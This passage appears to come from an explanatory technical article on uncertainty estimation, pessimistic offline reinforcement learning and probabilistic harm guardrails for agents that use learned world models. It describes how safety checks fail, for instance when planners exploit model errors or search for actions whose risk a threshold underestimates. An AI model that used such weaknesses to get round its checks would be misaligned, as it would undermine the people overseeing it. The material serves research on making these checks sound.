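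"Like the recorded ones" means that the scores are exchangeable, so every ordering of the old scores and the new one is equally probable. Exchangeability fails when the agent's behaviour changes. In the earlier example, a new policy raised the share of unfamiliar situations from 1% to 40%. If the error exceeds the threshold in 4% of familiar situations and all unfamiliar ones, the overall rate is just under 5% on the recordings but about 42% under the new policy. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same failure when hard cases are more common in use than in the calibration data. Planning also breaks exchangeability, because it favours plans that the model's errors make look better than they are.

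The problem is harder when the agent keeps learning. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that each new policy depends on earlier observations and also determines what data come next, so the observations are no longer independent. One remedy weights each old score by how much more often the new policy would produce that case. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says these methods have been held back in practice because the weights are hard to compute, especially for data with many dimensions. Weighting also cannot help with situations missing from the old data. Other methods, such as adaptive conformal inference, adjust the threshold only after misses occur.

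The same procedure can set a threshold on epistemic uncertainty, above which the agent treats a forecast as out of distribution. Seo and colleagues set this threshold using only familiar data because they have no labelled unfamiliar examples. They calibrate on whole recordings because successive steps within a recording depend on each other. For each recording, they find the level that most steps stay below, then apply the ranking rule to those levels. The method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that most steps of a new recording from the same source will stay below the threshold.

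Calibrating the threshold on familiar data limits false alarms on that data, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will catch unfamiliar cases. If the uncertainty score were a random number, the threshold would still flag the intended 5% of familiar steps, but it would also flag only 5% of unfamiliar ones. It flags unfamiliar steps more often only if the score tends to be higher for them, and the familiar data can't test that.

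A flag does not prove that a forecast is out of distribution. If one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the threshold flags every unfamiliar step and 5% of the familiar ones, only about 2% of the flagged steps are unfamiliar.

In the simulated car test, the filter with the calibrated threshold recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised 98% of safe states but only 43% of unsafe ones, so a designer who looked only at the safe states would have preferred the worse setting.

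### Biased dreams

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement rises when a forecast goes wrong. They studied the world model in Dreamer, a widely used learning system that compresses camera images into a short state and learns by imagining sequences of such states. They used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole, running as a two-legged "cheetah", hopping on one leg and running as a two-legged walker. They trained the system five times on each task, for a million steps each time, and tested two versions of the state, one made of continuous numbers and one of discrete categories.

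An ensemble of five extra networks learned to predict the next compressed state, and their disagreement was used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. From each training run, the researchers selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, to represent familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The model then generated ten 50-step predictions from each starting state. To measure the true error, the researchers decoded the predicted body positions and compared them with those from a simulator running the same actions.

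The forecast error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but the disagreement stayed low throughout from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, the disagreement began high, then quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts while the error kept growing. When the model received a real observation at every step, its forecasts from familiar starts stayed accurate, and those from unfamiliar starts improved.

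Berger and colleagues explain this as a drift towards familiar states. When they plotted the imagined sequences in two dimensions, those from unfamiliar starts curved back into familiar parts of the state space, where the five networks had plenty of data and their predictions agreed again. Each network predicts only what follows the imagined state, so their agreement doesn't show that the real robot would be in that state. In the same way, a model trained without any skids might predict one odd moment on ice and then continue as if on dry road, with its networks in full agreement.

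The researchers also compared predicted and actual rewards along 5,000 imagined sequences per task and found that the model consistently overestimated the rewards, probably because the states familiar to it were mostly those of a well-trained agent performing well. A safety check based on such a model could also be too optimistic if the model's data contain few failures.

The researchers call the drift plots observations rather than definitive findings. The unfamiliar starts were the most extreme of many candidates, so selection alone would likely have caused some fall in disagreement. But selection can't explain the results from familiar starts, where the error grew and the disagreement never rose. Vakalis found a related drift in another image-based world model, whose predictions moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories. However, a stricter test for an attracting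 region, specified in advance, was inconclusive.

A check can partly allow for the drift by using the highest disagreement anywhere along the forecast. That would preserve the early warning from a forecast that starts in unfamiliar conditions, but a forecast that starts in familiar conditions and slowly goes wrong gives no such warning. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) builds into the model a doubt score that accumulates over the imagined steps. On four world models, this score rose when a forecast drifted, while 17 existing measures barely moved or moved the wrong way. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates will not be enough and that the way the model forms its compressed states has to change.

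### Where disagreement does track error

Results are better for models that predict joint angles and speeds directly, without images. Lu and colleagues trained ensembles on recordings of a simulated cheetah and a one-legged hopper, then tested them on recordings of other policies. The rank correlation between ensemble disagreement and true error was 0.82 for the cheetah and 0.79 for the hopper. They next trained policies inside the models without any safeguard and picked the five that exploited model errors most. On the states these policies visited, the correlation fell to 0.61 for the cheetah and stayed at 0.79 for the hopper. The drop for the cheetah is a concern for safety checks because a planner steers the agent toward exactly these states.

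The formula also matters. A measure based on how much the networks' log-likelihoods varied used the same networks, but on the exploiting policies it had a correlation of only 0.04 for the cheetah and 0.50 for the hopper.

These figures are consistent with *Biased Dreams*. Lu and colleagues placed the simulator in each imagined state and measured only the next step's error. Berger and colleagues measured the error accumulated since the start, and they also consider disagreement informative about single steps. But the two kinds of model seem to fail differently over long forecasts. When Berger and colleagues ran a joint-angle model from an unfamiliar start, its predictions became visibly unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the failure was easy to detect. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that under certain conditions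 disagreement in such models can't fall to zero away from the data. Its method penalizes imagined outcomes according to this disagreement.

Disagreement tracks error less consistently in image-based models. Vakalis tested five versions of one such model, which predicts visual features. Their disagreement ranked the errors fairly well when the actions came from a trained policy, with a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. An ensemble validated on ordinary behaviour may therefore give no useful warning of errors when the agent behaves strangely.

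### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Some researchers doubt that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is sound. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025) gives an example in which accepted definitions conflict. A learner has narrowed its hypotheses down to two, and an event is certain under one and impossible under the other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many are left. The first definition is the useful one for a safety check, since the two hypotheses may call for opposite actions.

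The post also cites a test of 12 estimation methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The supposedly aleatoric estimate was about as good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the epistemic one. The formulas separate the block towers perfectly in theory, but in practice they may measure nearly the same thing.

Young objects that no classification can satisfy both the standard formula and the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty. The formula counts uncertainty about the hidden fact as epistemic, but the definition says that epistemic uncertainty disappears with more training data, and more of the same data never reveals the fact. Defenders can reply that epistemic uncertainty only ever had to be reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young accepts that this is consistent but answers that working systems rely on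 a stronger assumption. For example, some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, which helps only if that data can reduce it.

Other work defends a weaker form of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is clear once the analyst has chosen a model. For example, a coin toss is random in a model that ignores the coin's motion, but predictable in principle in one that includes it. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the two estimates behave differently if the system learns them separately. In its classifiers, the epistemic estimate was higher on wrong answers. The aleatoric estimate was nearly the same on right and wrong answers, but followed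 the ambiguity of the input. This suggests that the high correlations between the two estimates come partly from computing both from the same predictions.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that many of the competing formulas follow from a single framework, each with a different measure of loss. This answers the complaint that the definitions are arbitrary. The framework also contains a term that compares the model with reality. That term would reveal the error on the cracked tower, but according to the paper, the model generally can't compute it.

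*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* instead proposes starting from the decision and defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. In the braking example, suppose only a collision counts as a loss and the car approaches at 5 m/s. It would stop in about 1.6 m on good grip and 6.25 m on a slippery road, both well within the 15 m available. The agent's uncertainty for this decision is therefore zero, even though it knows no more about the road than before.

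## Pessimism in model-based reinforcement learning

An agent that can estimate its model's error can subtract that estimate from the predicted reward, so that an action has to look better by more than the likely error before the agent takes it. Most of the theory behind this form of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try out actions while learning.

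### Why fixed data call for low estimates

An agent that is free to experiment often does the reverse and adds its uncertainty to its estimates. It can correct an overestimate by trying the action and seeing what happens, but it may never retry a good action that it underrates. For an offline agent, overestimates are the greater danger because nothing corrects them before the agent acts on them, while an underestimate only makes it miss some extra reward. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the difference to coverage, meaning how well the data include the situations that matter. An offline agent is limited to the coverage in its recordings, whereas an exploring agent can collect more data.

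Suppose a warehouse robot can lift a box with a side grip or a top grip. Each attempt earns a score that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The recorded attempts include 100 side grips, with an average score of 1.0, and 4 top grips, with an average score of 1.3. An average of N attempts has a standard error of 1/√N, so the standard error is 0.1 for the side grip and 0.5 for the top grip.

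| Rule | Side grip | Top grip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.0 | 1.3 | top |
| Average minus two standard errors | 0.8 | 0.3 | side |
| Average plus two standard errors | 1.2 | 2.3 | top |

If the true averages are 1.0 for the side grip and 0.5 for the top grip, a robot that goes by the plain average and picks the top grip loses 0.5 on every box. The top grip would look better than the side grip in about 16% of datasets. With ten rarely tried grips, each as poor as the top grip, at least one would look better about 80% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors cuts that chance to about 5%. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem spurious correlation. It is the optimizer's curse again, and it is worse when some actions have few recordings.

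If the top grip really does average 1.3, pessimism makes the robot lose 0.3 on every box, and it never finds out. A robot free to experiment would probably have noticed within a few dozen attempts.

### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy inside a learned world model and reduce every predicted reward:

r̃(z, a) = r(z, a) − λu(z, a)

Here u estimates the model's one-step error for action a in state z, and λ sets the price of a unit of error.

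The justification uses the same telescoping argument as the simulation lemma. The gap between a policy's predicted and true return (its total discounted reward) is a sum over the steps the policy takes in the model. Each step contributes the difference in value between the predicted next state and the real one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so a one-step error of u, in total variation distance, changes the return by at most γu/(1 − γ). Setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) makes the penalty λu equal to this bound. The penalised return of any policy is then no higher than its true return, as long as u is never smaller than the true error.

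A guarantee follows in a few steps. Write J(π) for the true return of policy π, J̃(π) for its penalised return, and E(π) for the discounted total of u that it meets in the model. The model can underrate π by at most λE(π), and the penalty takes off another λE(π), so J̃(π) is at least J(π) − 2λE(π). The agent picks the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return. For every policy π, therefore,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λE(π)

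The agent's policy does nearly as well as any policy whose path the model predicts accurately. Those policies should include the one that produced the recordings.

The theoretical λ is too large in practice. With γ = 0.99 it equals 99, so an error of one percentage point subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, almost the largest reward available. Yu and colleagues therefore let the user choose λ. They also have no u that is guaranteed to be at least as large as the error, so they use the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls this a "max aleatory" estimator, because it measures the noise the networks predict rather than how much their predictions differ.

 

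Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO beat the same learning method without the penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. On recordings of a running cheetah controlled by a half-trained policy and an expert policy, MOPO scored 63.3 and the method without the penalty scored 9.7. The exception was the same mix of recordings for a one-legged hopper, where MOPO scored 23.7, the method without the penalty scored 56.0, and simply imitating the recordings scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in the data.

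An agent trained with this penalty can still outperform the behavior in its data. Given recordings of a cheetah running and a new reward for jumping, MOPO earned about 4,000 points, while the best recorded run would have earned about 1,800. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a similar penalty to train controllers for real robots.

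### MOReL: a bad end for the unknown

*MOReL* (2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, rather than applying a penalty that grows with uncertainty. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the rule: a pair counts as unknown if ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold. The method then builds a modified world in which known pairs behave as the model predicts, while every unknown pair earns a large negative reward, −κ, and leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave. An ordinary planner working in this world avoids unknown pairs because their predicted outcome is so bad.

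According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), the gap between performance in the real and modified environments depends on how well the recordings represent the starting states, the largest model error on known state-action pairs, and how soon the best policy would reach an unknown pair. With plenty of data, only the last matters much.

HALT has to be worse than carrying on. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that ends the forecast and gives zero reward from then on. Zero is low enough if ordinary rewards are positive. But if a delivery robot loses a point for every second on the road, ending the forecast early would stop the losses, so the robot would head for situations its model doesn't know well.

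*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL's approach as truncation and MOPO's as a negative bonus. Suppose a route has one uncertain step with a penalty of 3, and the rest of the route earns 10 more reward than the alternative. A MOPO policy would take the route, while a MOReL policy would avoid it if the step's uncertainty were over the threshold. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in letting a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That makes sense when the agent can recover from a mistake. A hard limit is safer when one step can cause an irreversible accident, though a step just under the threshold gets no penalty.

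### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues apply the penalty while calculating values, and obtain a guarantee that shows which data matter. Their algorithm works backwards from the last of H steps. At each step it estimates the value of every action in every state and subtracts a penalty Γ:

Q(z, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(z, a)

In each state, the policy chooses the action with the highest Q, and that Q becomes the state's value when calculating values one step earlier. The penalty is the exploration bonus with its sign reversed.

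The guarantee requires Γ to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once, with some chosen probability. When that holds, the agent's expected loss compared with the best possible policy, π*, satisfies

loss ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ over the H steps of π*)

To see why, let ι be the amount by which Q falls short of the action's true value, taking the algorithm's own value for the next state as given. The estimate is off by at most Γ in either direction and the algorithm then subtracts Γ, so ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. Jin and colleagues show that the loss is the sum of ι along the best policy's path, minus the sum of ι along the agent's own path, plus a term for any failure to choose the highest Q. That last term can't be positive because the agent always chooses the highest Q. Subtracting the sum along the agent's own path can't increase the loss either,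 because ι is never negative. The loss is therefore at most the sum of 2Γ along the best policy's path.

Without the penalty, the agent would choose its path partly because it overestimated the path's value, so ι would often be negative there. The loss would then depend on errors anywhere such overestimates might lead the agent.

In the grip example, Γ is 0.2 for the side grip and 1.0 for the top grip. If both averages are within two standard errors of the truth and the side grip is really better, the robot loses at most 0.4, however few top grips the recordings contain. If the top grip is better, it loses at most 2.0.

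Longer tasks work the same way. Suppose a task has finitely many states and no randomness, and the recordings contain each of the ten steps on the best path 99 times. Jin and colleagues' penalty for each of those steps is then β/√(99 + 1), where β is a scaling constant, and the bound is 2β. With 399 recordings of each step, the bound falls to β, and recordings of anything else don't change it.

Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, call this requirement single-policy coverage and consider it arguably the weakest that allows accurate learning. Older guarantees needed data on every action in every reachable state, which for a car would include recordings of crashes. Under single-policy coverage, recordings of good driving are enough, because the penalty rules out dangerous manoeuvres for being absent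 from the data. But if the recordings leave out part of the best policy's path, the bound is large there, and Steier notes that no method can then reliably improve without further assumptions.

For worlds whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat their bound in the worst case by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

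### Planning against the worst model

These methods have a common general form, the robust decision process. The agent keeps a set M of models that fit the data and chooses the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over m in M of J(π, m)

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes pessimistic methods as versions of this problem that differ in the set of models and in how strictly they guard against the worst one. For MOPO, M contains every model within u of the learned one. Yu and colleagues' argument applies to each of these models, so the penalised return is a lower bound on the worst-case return. For MOReL, M contains models that match the learned one on known pairs and can do anything on unknown ones, and HALT represents the worst of these. In the grip example, the set contains every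 pair of true averages within two standard errors of the recorded ones, and its worst cases are the 0.8 and 0.3 in the table.

Planning against a set of possible models can make an agent more pessimistic than its uncertainty warrants. Suppose a drone has to fly out and back along the same line in a steady wind of unknown direction. A leg uses 14 units of charge against the wind and 7 with it, so the trip takes 21 units whichever way the wind blows. A planner that picks the worst model separately at each step assumes a headwind both ways and budgets 28 units. With a 24-unit battery, it rejects the trip even though either wind direction would be safe. Penalties added up step by step have the same flaw, since they ignore errors that would cancel.

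### Setting the penalty

In the grip example, if λ multiplies each standard error, any λ below 0.75 is too small to stop the robot choosing the top grip. A λ that is too large causes the opposite mistake. If the recordings held 25 top grips with an average of 2.0, the top grip's lead over the side grip would be about 4.5 times the standard error of that lead, so luck would be a very unlikely explanation. A robot with λ above 10 would still choose the side grip.

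Ni and colleagues measured the effect by adding a penalty to an agent that normally has none. Over the 12 D4RL datasets for running and hopping robots, the average score was 80.1 without the penalty and 80.4 with λ = 0.2, but 73.1 with λ = 1 and 57.4 with λ = 5. The best λ varied between datasets.

Researchers usually tune settings like λ by running the trained policy in the real task, which for a benchmark is a simulator. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this defeats the purpose of offline learning. A hospital, for example, can't try several values of λ on patients to find out which are too small.

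No value of λ helps when u doesn't reflect the model's error. Suppose plan A has a predicted return of 5, which is correct, and an uncertainty of 1. Plan B has a predicted return of 6 and a true return of −10, but its uncertainty is only 0.1 because the ensemble's networks all make the same mistake. With λ = 0, the agent prefers B by 6 to 5. Raising λ to 5 widens the margin to 5.5 against 0, because the penalty lowers A's score more than B's.

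Akgül and colleagues checked how often the penalty was at least as large as the error it had to cover. MOPO's penalty was large enough on between 1% and 14% of the steps, depending on the dataset, although its guarantee requires this everywhere. MOPO still averaged a score of 67.6 on those datasets. A penalty can evidently steer an agent towards familiar situations without bounding the error, as long as the penalty tends to be larger where the error is larger. That may be enough for a good score, but a safety argument that relies on the guarantee holds only if the penalty does bound the error.

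### Carrying uncertainty through to the value

MOPO's u measures uncertainty about the next state, which is a poor guide to how much that uncertainty matters. A robot may be unsure whether a bottle will roll left or right across a wide table, even though either is fine. Near the edge, it may be unsure of the bottle's next position by only one centimetre, but that centimetre can determine whether the bottle falls and breaks.

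MOBILE, a later method, draws several possible next states from the world model, estimates the value of each, and uses the spread of those values as the penalty. It uses ten samples, so its estimate of the spread is noisy. MOMBO, a method from Akgül and colleagues, replaces the sampling with a calculation. It describes the next state by a mean and a variance and passes both through each layer of the network that estimates value. For example, a common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. MOMBO treats that output as a new bell curve and passes it to the next layer. The penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation from the last layer.

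| Method | Final score, average of 12 datasets | Average score during training | Steps on which the penalty covered the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 67.6 | 57.5 | 1–14% |
| MOBILE | 79.8 | 67.7 | 3–85% |
| MOMBO | 79.5 | 70.5 | 16–74% |

MOMBO learns faster than MOBILE but ends at about the same score. Its advantage was clearer in a test closer to real use, where MOMBO averaged 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9. All three methods used the same fixed penalty setting in that test, and only 1% of the data came from the better policy. None of the three covers the error reliably, and Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that MOMBO remains limited by the accuracy of the world model.

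### The case against explicit pessimism

Jin and colleagues' optimality result concerns the worst case, and another rule may do better on average. Ni and colleagues (first published in December 2025) argue that an agent should maximize its average return across a posterior over world models, without deliberately lowering its estimates.

Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The recorded data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays that arm. The Bayesian agent has a memory and has trained on many possible payout rates for the other arm, so it tries the unknown arm briefly and then settles on whichever is better. Over 100 plays, always choosing the known arm wins about 50 times. If the Bayesian agent spends ten plays on the trial, it wins about 90 times when the unknown arm pays 90% of the time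 and about 46 times when it pays 10%, so the possible gain is ten times the possible loss. They also prove that, for lopsided data like these, the policy with the best average beats the pessimistic one by a definite margin.

The example depends on a bad trial doing little harm. If the unknown arm could destroy the machine, ten trials would be too many, and the average would favour the Bayesian agent only if its posterior gave that outcome too little probability or its reward function gave it too small a penalty.

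The full method, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 world models to approximate the posterior. Each imagined run uses a single model from start to finish, so that an agent with memory can learn to work out which world it is in. The runs are also longer than the short ones used in earlier methods. On most tasks, a quarter of them lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

Ni and colleagues use long forecasts, even though model errors accumulate, because every imagined run ends with an estimate of the value still to come, and without a penalty this estimate tends to be far too high. Discounting shrinks its influence as the run gets longer. With γ = 0.99, the final estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. To limit the model's own errors, NEUBAY restricts how far the predicted state can move in one step, and ends a run when ensemble disagreement exceeds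 the highest level found in the training data. It therefore still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop trusting the model, but it ends the run with an ordinary value estimate, whereas MOReL ends it with a large penalty. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cutoff to the 90th percentile of disagreement, runs became shorter, value estimates rose sharply, and the average score on the 12 running and hopping datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

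They compared NEUBAY with leading pessimistic methods on 33 datasets:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and hopping (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the lower average on all four, though it set new records on 7 individual datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage and 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty raised its score on one narrow hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but in the mazes even a small penalty made its results much worse.

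These results show that offline learning does not always need a penalty. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the scores are average returns in simulators where a fall only lowers the score, and because Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset using performance in the real task. They suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

### A low estimate of reward is not a limit on harm

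An agent that maximises a perfect lower bound on return can still choose a dangerous plan. Suppose a car on a fast route has a 95% chance of arriving, which earns 10 points, and a 5% chance of crashing, which loses 100 points. The expected return is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. A slow route with no risk earns 4. A pessimistic agent that knows these rewards and probabilities exactly takes the fast route, because it has no uncertainty left to penalise.

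A lower bound on expected return implies some limit on harm. If a trip without a crash returns at most R, a trip with a crash returns −C, and the expected return is at least L, then the chance of a crash is at most (R − L)/(R + C). For the fast route, this is 5.5/110, or 5%. To show that the chance is below 0.1%, the agent would need a lower bound of at least 9.89 out of a possible 10. Few useful plans could meet that, since any delay or detour also lowers the return. If the designers left the harm out of the reward, a lower bound on return doesn't limit it at all.

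Uncertainty penalties also depend on how unfamiliar a situation is, not how dangerous it is. If 5% of the recorded trips on a road ended in a crash, the model may predict the risk accurately and with little uncertainty, so the penalty is small, while a harmless new road gets a large penalty. To keep the chance of a crash below a fixed limit, an agent needs a separate estimate of that chance, raised where the model is uncertain, and must reject any plan whose estimate exceeds the limit, however high the plan's reward.

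## Bounding the probability of harm across rival hypotheses

An agent can estimate the chance of harm cautiously by calculating it under every hypothesis that still fits the data reasonably well and using the highest figure. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, this figure is at least as high as the true probability.

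### The guaranteed safe AI scheme

The check follows a scheme called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme combines a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable states of the world, and a verifier that determines whether an action or policy violates the specification. The aim is a numerical guarantee of safety, which good test results can't provide. It is still unknown whether anyone can build powerful AI this way.

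In the version by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, the world model is a posterior over hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the data arise. The specification is a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs. The verifier calculates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action leads to H = 1, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a limit C. It checks each action when the agent proposes it, because nobody can test a system in every possible situation beforehand. Researchers often call such a check a guardrail.

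### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a software agent wants to delete an old folder to free up disk space, and it has three hypotheses about the folder.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs it | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Other programs use it | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| It holds the only copy of customer records | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

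The last column adds up to 0.063, the average chance of harm. A check that compares this average with a limit of 0.1 approves the deletion. But if other programs do use the folder, the real chance of harm is 0.5.

A check that used the highest probability of harm under any conceivable hypothesis would block almost every action, since nearly every action would be disastrous under some far-fetched hypothesis. The check therefore has to drop implausible hypotheses while keeping the true one, without knowing which one is true.

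### The bound for independent data

The simpler bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that no two hypotheses make identical predictions, and that the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis. In the earlier road example, the camera reports a wet surface on 60% of slippery roads and 20% of roads with good grip, so a wet report triples the odds that the road is slippery and a dry report halves them. Twenty independent reports from a slippery road would typically include 12 wet and 8 dry. Together they multiply the odds by 3¹²/2⁸, or about 2,100, raising the probability of a slippery road from 10% to 99.6%.

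The check picks the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Write p and h for the posterior and predicted harm of that hypothesis, and p\* and h\* for those of the truth. Once the truth has the highest posterior,

p\* × h ≥ p × h ≥ p\* × h\*

The left inequality holds because p\* is at least p, and the right one holds because the check picked the largest product. Dividing by p\* gives h ≥ h\*, so the predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. For the folder, the check picks the hypothesis that other programs use it and rejects the deletion because 0.5 is over the limit.

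The true hypothesis eventually becomes and remains the most probable, but the proof doesn't give the number of observations this takes. If the folder holds the only copy of customer records, the true chance of harm is 0.9, so the check's figure of 0.5 is too low. An agent's data are also rarely independent, because its own choices affect what it observes.

### The bound for changing data

When the data depend on the agent's behaviour, the true hypothesis may never become the most probable one. For example, an agent that never looks inside a folder may get no evidence about its contents. But the true hypothesis is also unlikely to become much less probable relative to its rivals.

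When a road is slippery, the odds against the truth are the odds that the grip is good. A wet report comes 60% of the time and divides these odds by 3. A dry report comes 40% of the time and doubles them. On average, a report multiplies the odds by 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The same calculation works for other hypotheses and data, so the odds against the truth never rise on average as long as the truth generates the data.

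A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value, a result known as Ville's inequality. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this to a share price. If a share had more than a one in ten chance of rising tenfold, an investor could buy it, wait for that rise and make a profit on average. They apply the inequality to 1 divided by the true hypothesis's posterior probability, which never rises on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. With δ = 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that it ever drops below a twentieth of its prior.

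The rule for choosing the plausible set relies on this result:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior, highest first.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Find the highest chance of harm that any of the kept hypotheses predicts.
4. Reject the action if that chance exceeds C.

In the folder example with α = 0.05, the hypothesis that nobody needs the folder stays because the top-ranked hypothesis always does. The hypothesis that other programs use it stays because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99 (about 0.05). The customer-records hypothesis drops out because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest chance of harm under the remaining hypotheses is 0.5, so the check rejects the deletion.

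If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in the plausible set at every step. The combined posterior in the second step never exceeds 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α stays in the set. While the true hypothesis is in the set, the highest chance of harm predicted by any hypothesis in the set is at least the true chance.

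This bound holds for every step and every possible action at once, so a planner can't invalidate it by searching thousands of actions for one whose risk the check underestimates, although the same search would undermine a conformal threshold. The protection depends on calculating the posterior exactly.

### How small α has to be

If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and the designers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The example's α of 0.05 is a hundred times too large, and it would still be too large for a guarantee at that failure rate if the prior were 0.5.

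With α just below 0.0005, the customer-records hypothesis stays in the set and the check uses 0.9. Many less likely hypotheses could stay too. When the leading hypothesis has a posterior of 0.90, at most three hypotheses can qualify at α = 0.05, but about 200 can at α = 0.0005. Since the designers don't know which hypothesis is true, they must choose α for the smallest prior they want the guarantee to cover.

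Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't require a plausible set. The bound is the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior and its predicted harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. For the folder, this is 0.045/0.0005 = 90, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

To test these rules, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues simulated a ten-armed slot machine that can explode. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates its posterior after every pull. It picks arms at random, but favours those with higher expected rewards.

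The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a set level, roughly the best arm's average reward across random machines. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates situations where a goal such as profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes or the check rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

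| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true hypothesis (for comparison) | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average over the posterior | No deaths at strict limits; at looser ones, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true hypothesis |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Rejects almost every arm, so few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the average |
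| Plausible set, α near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, so frequent deaths, but more reward up to a point |
| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as the plausible set with α near 0 |

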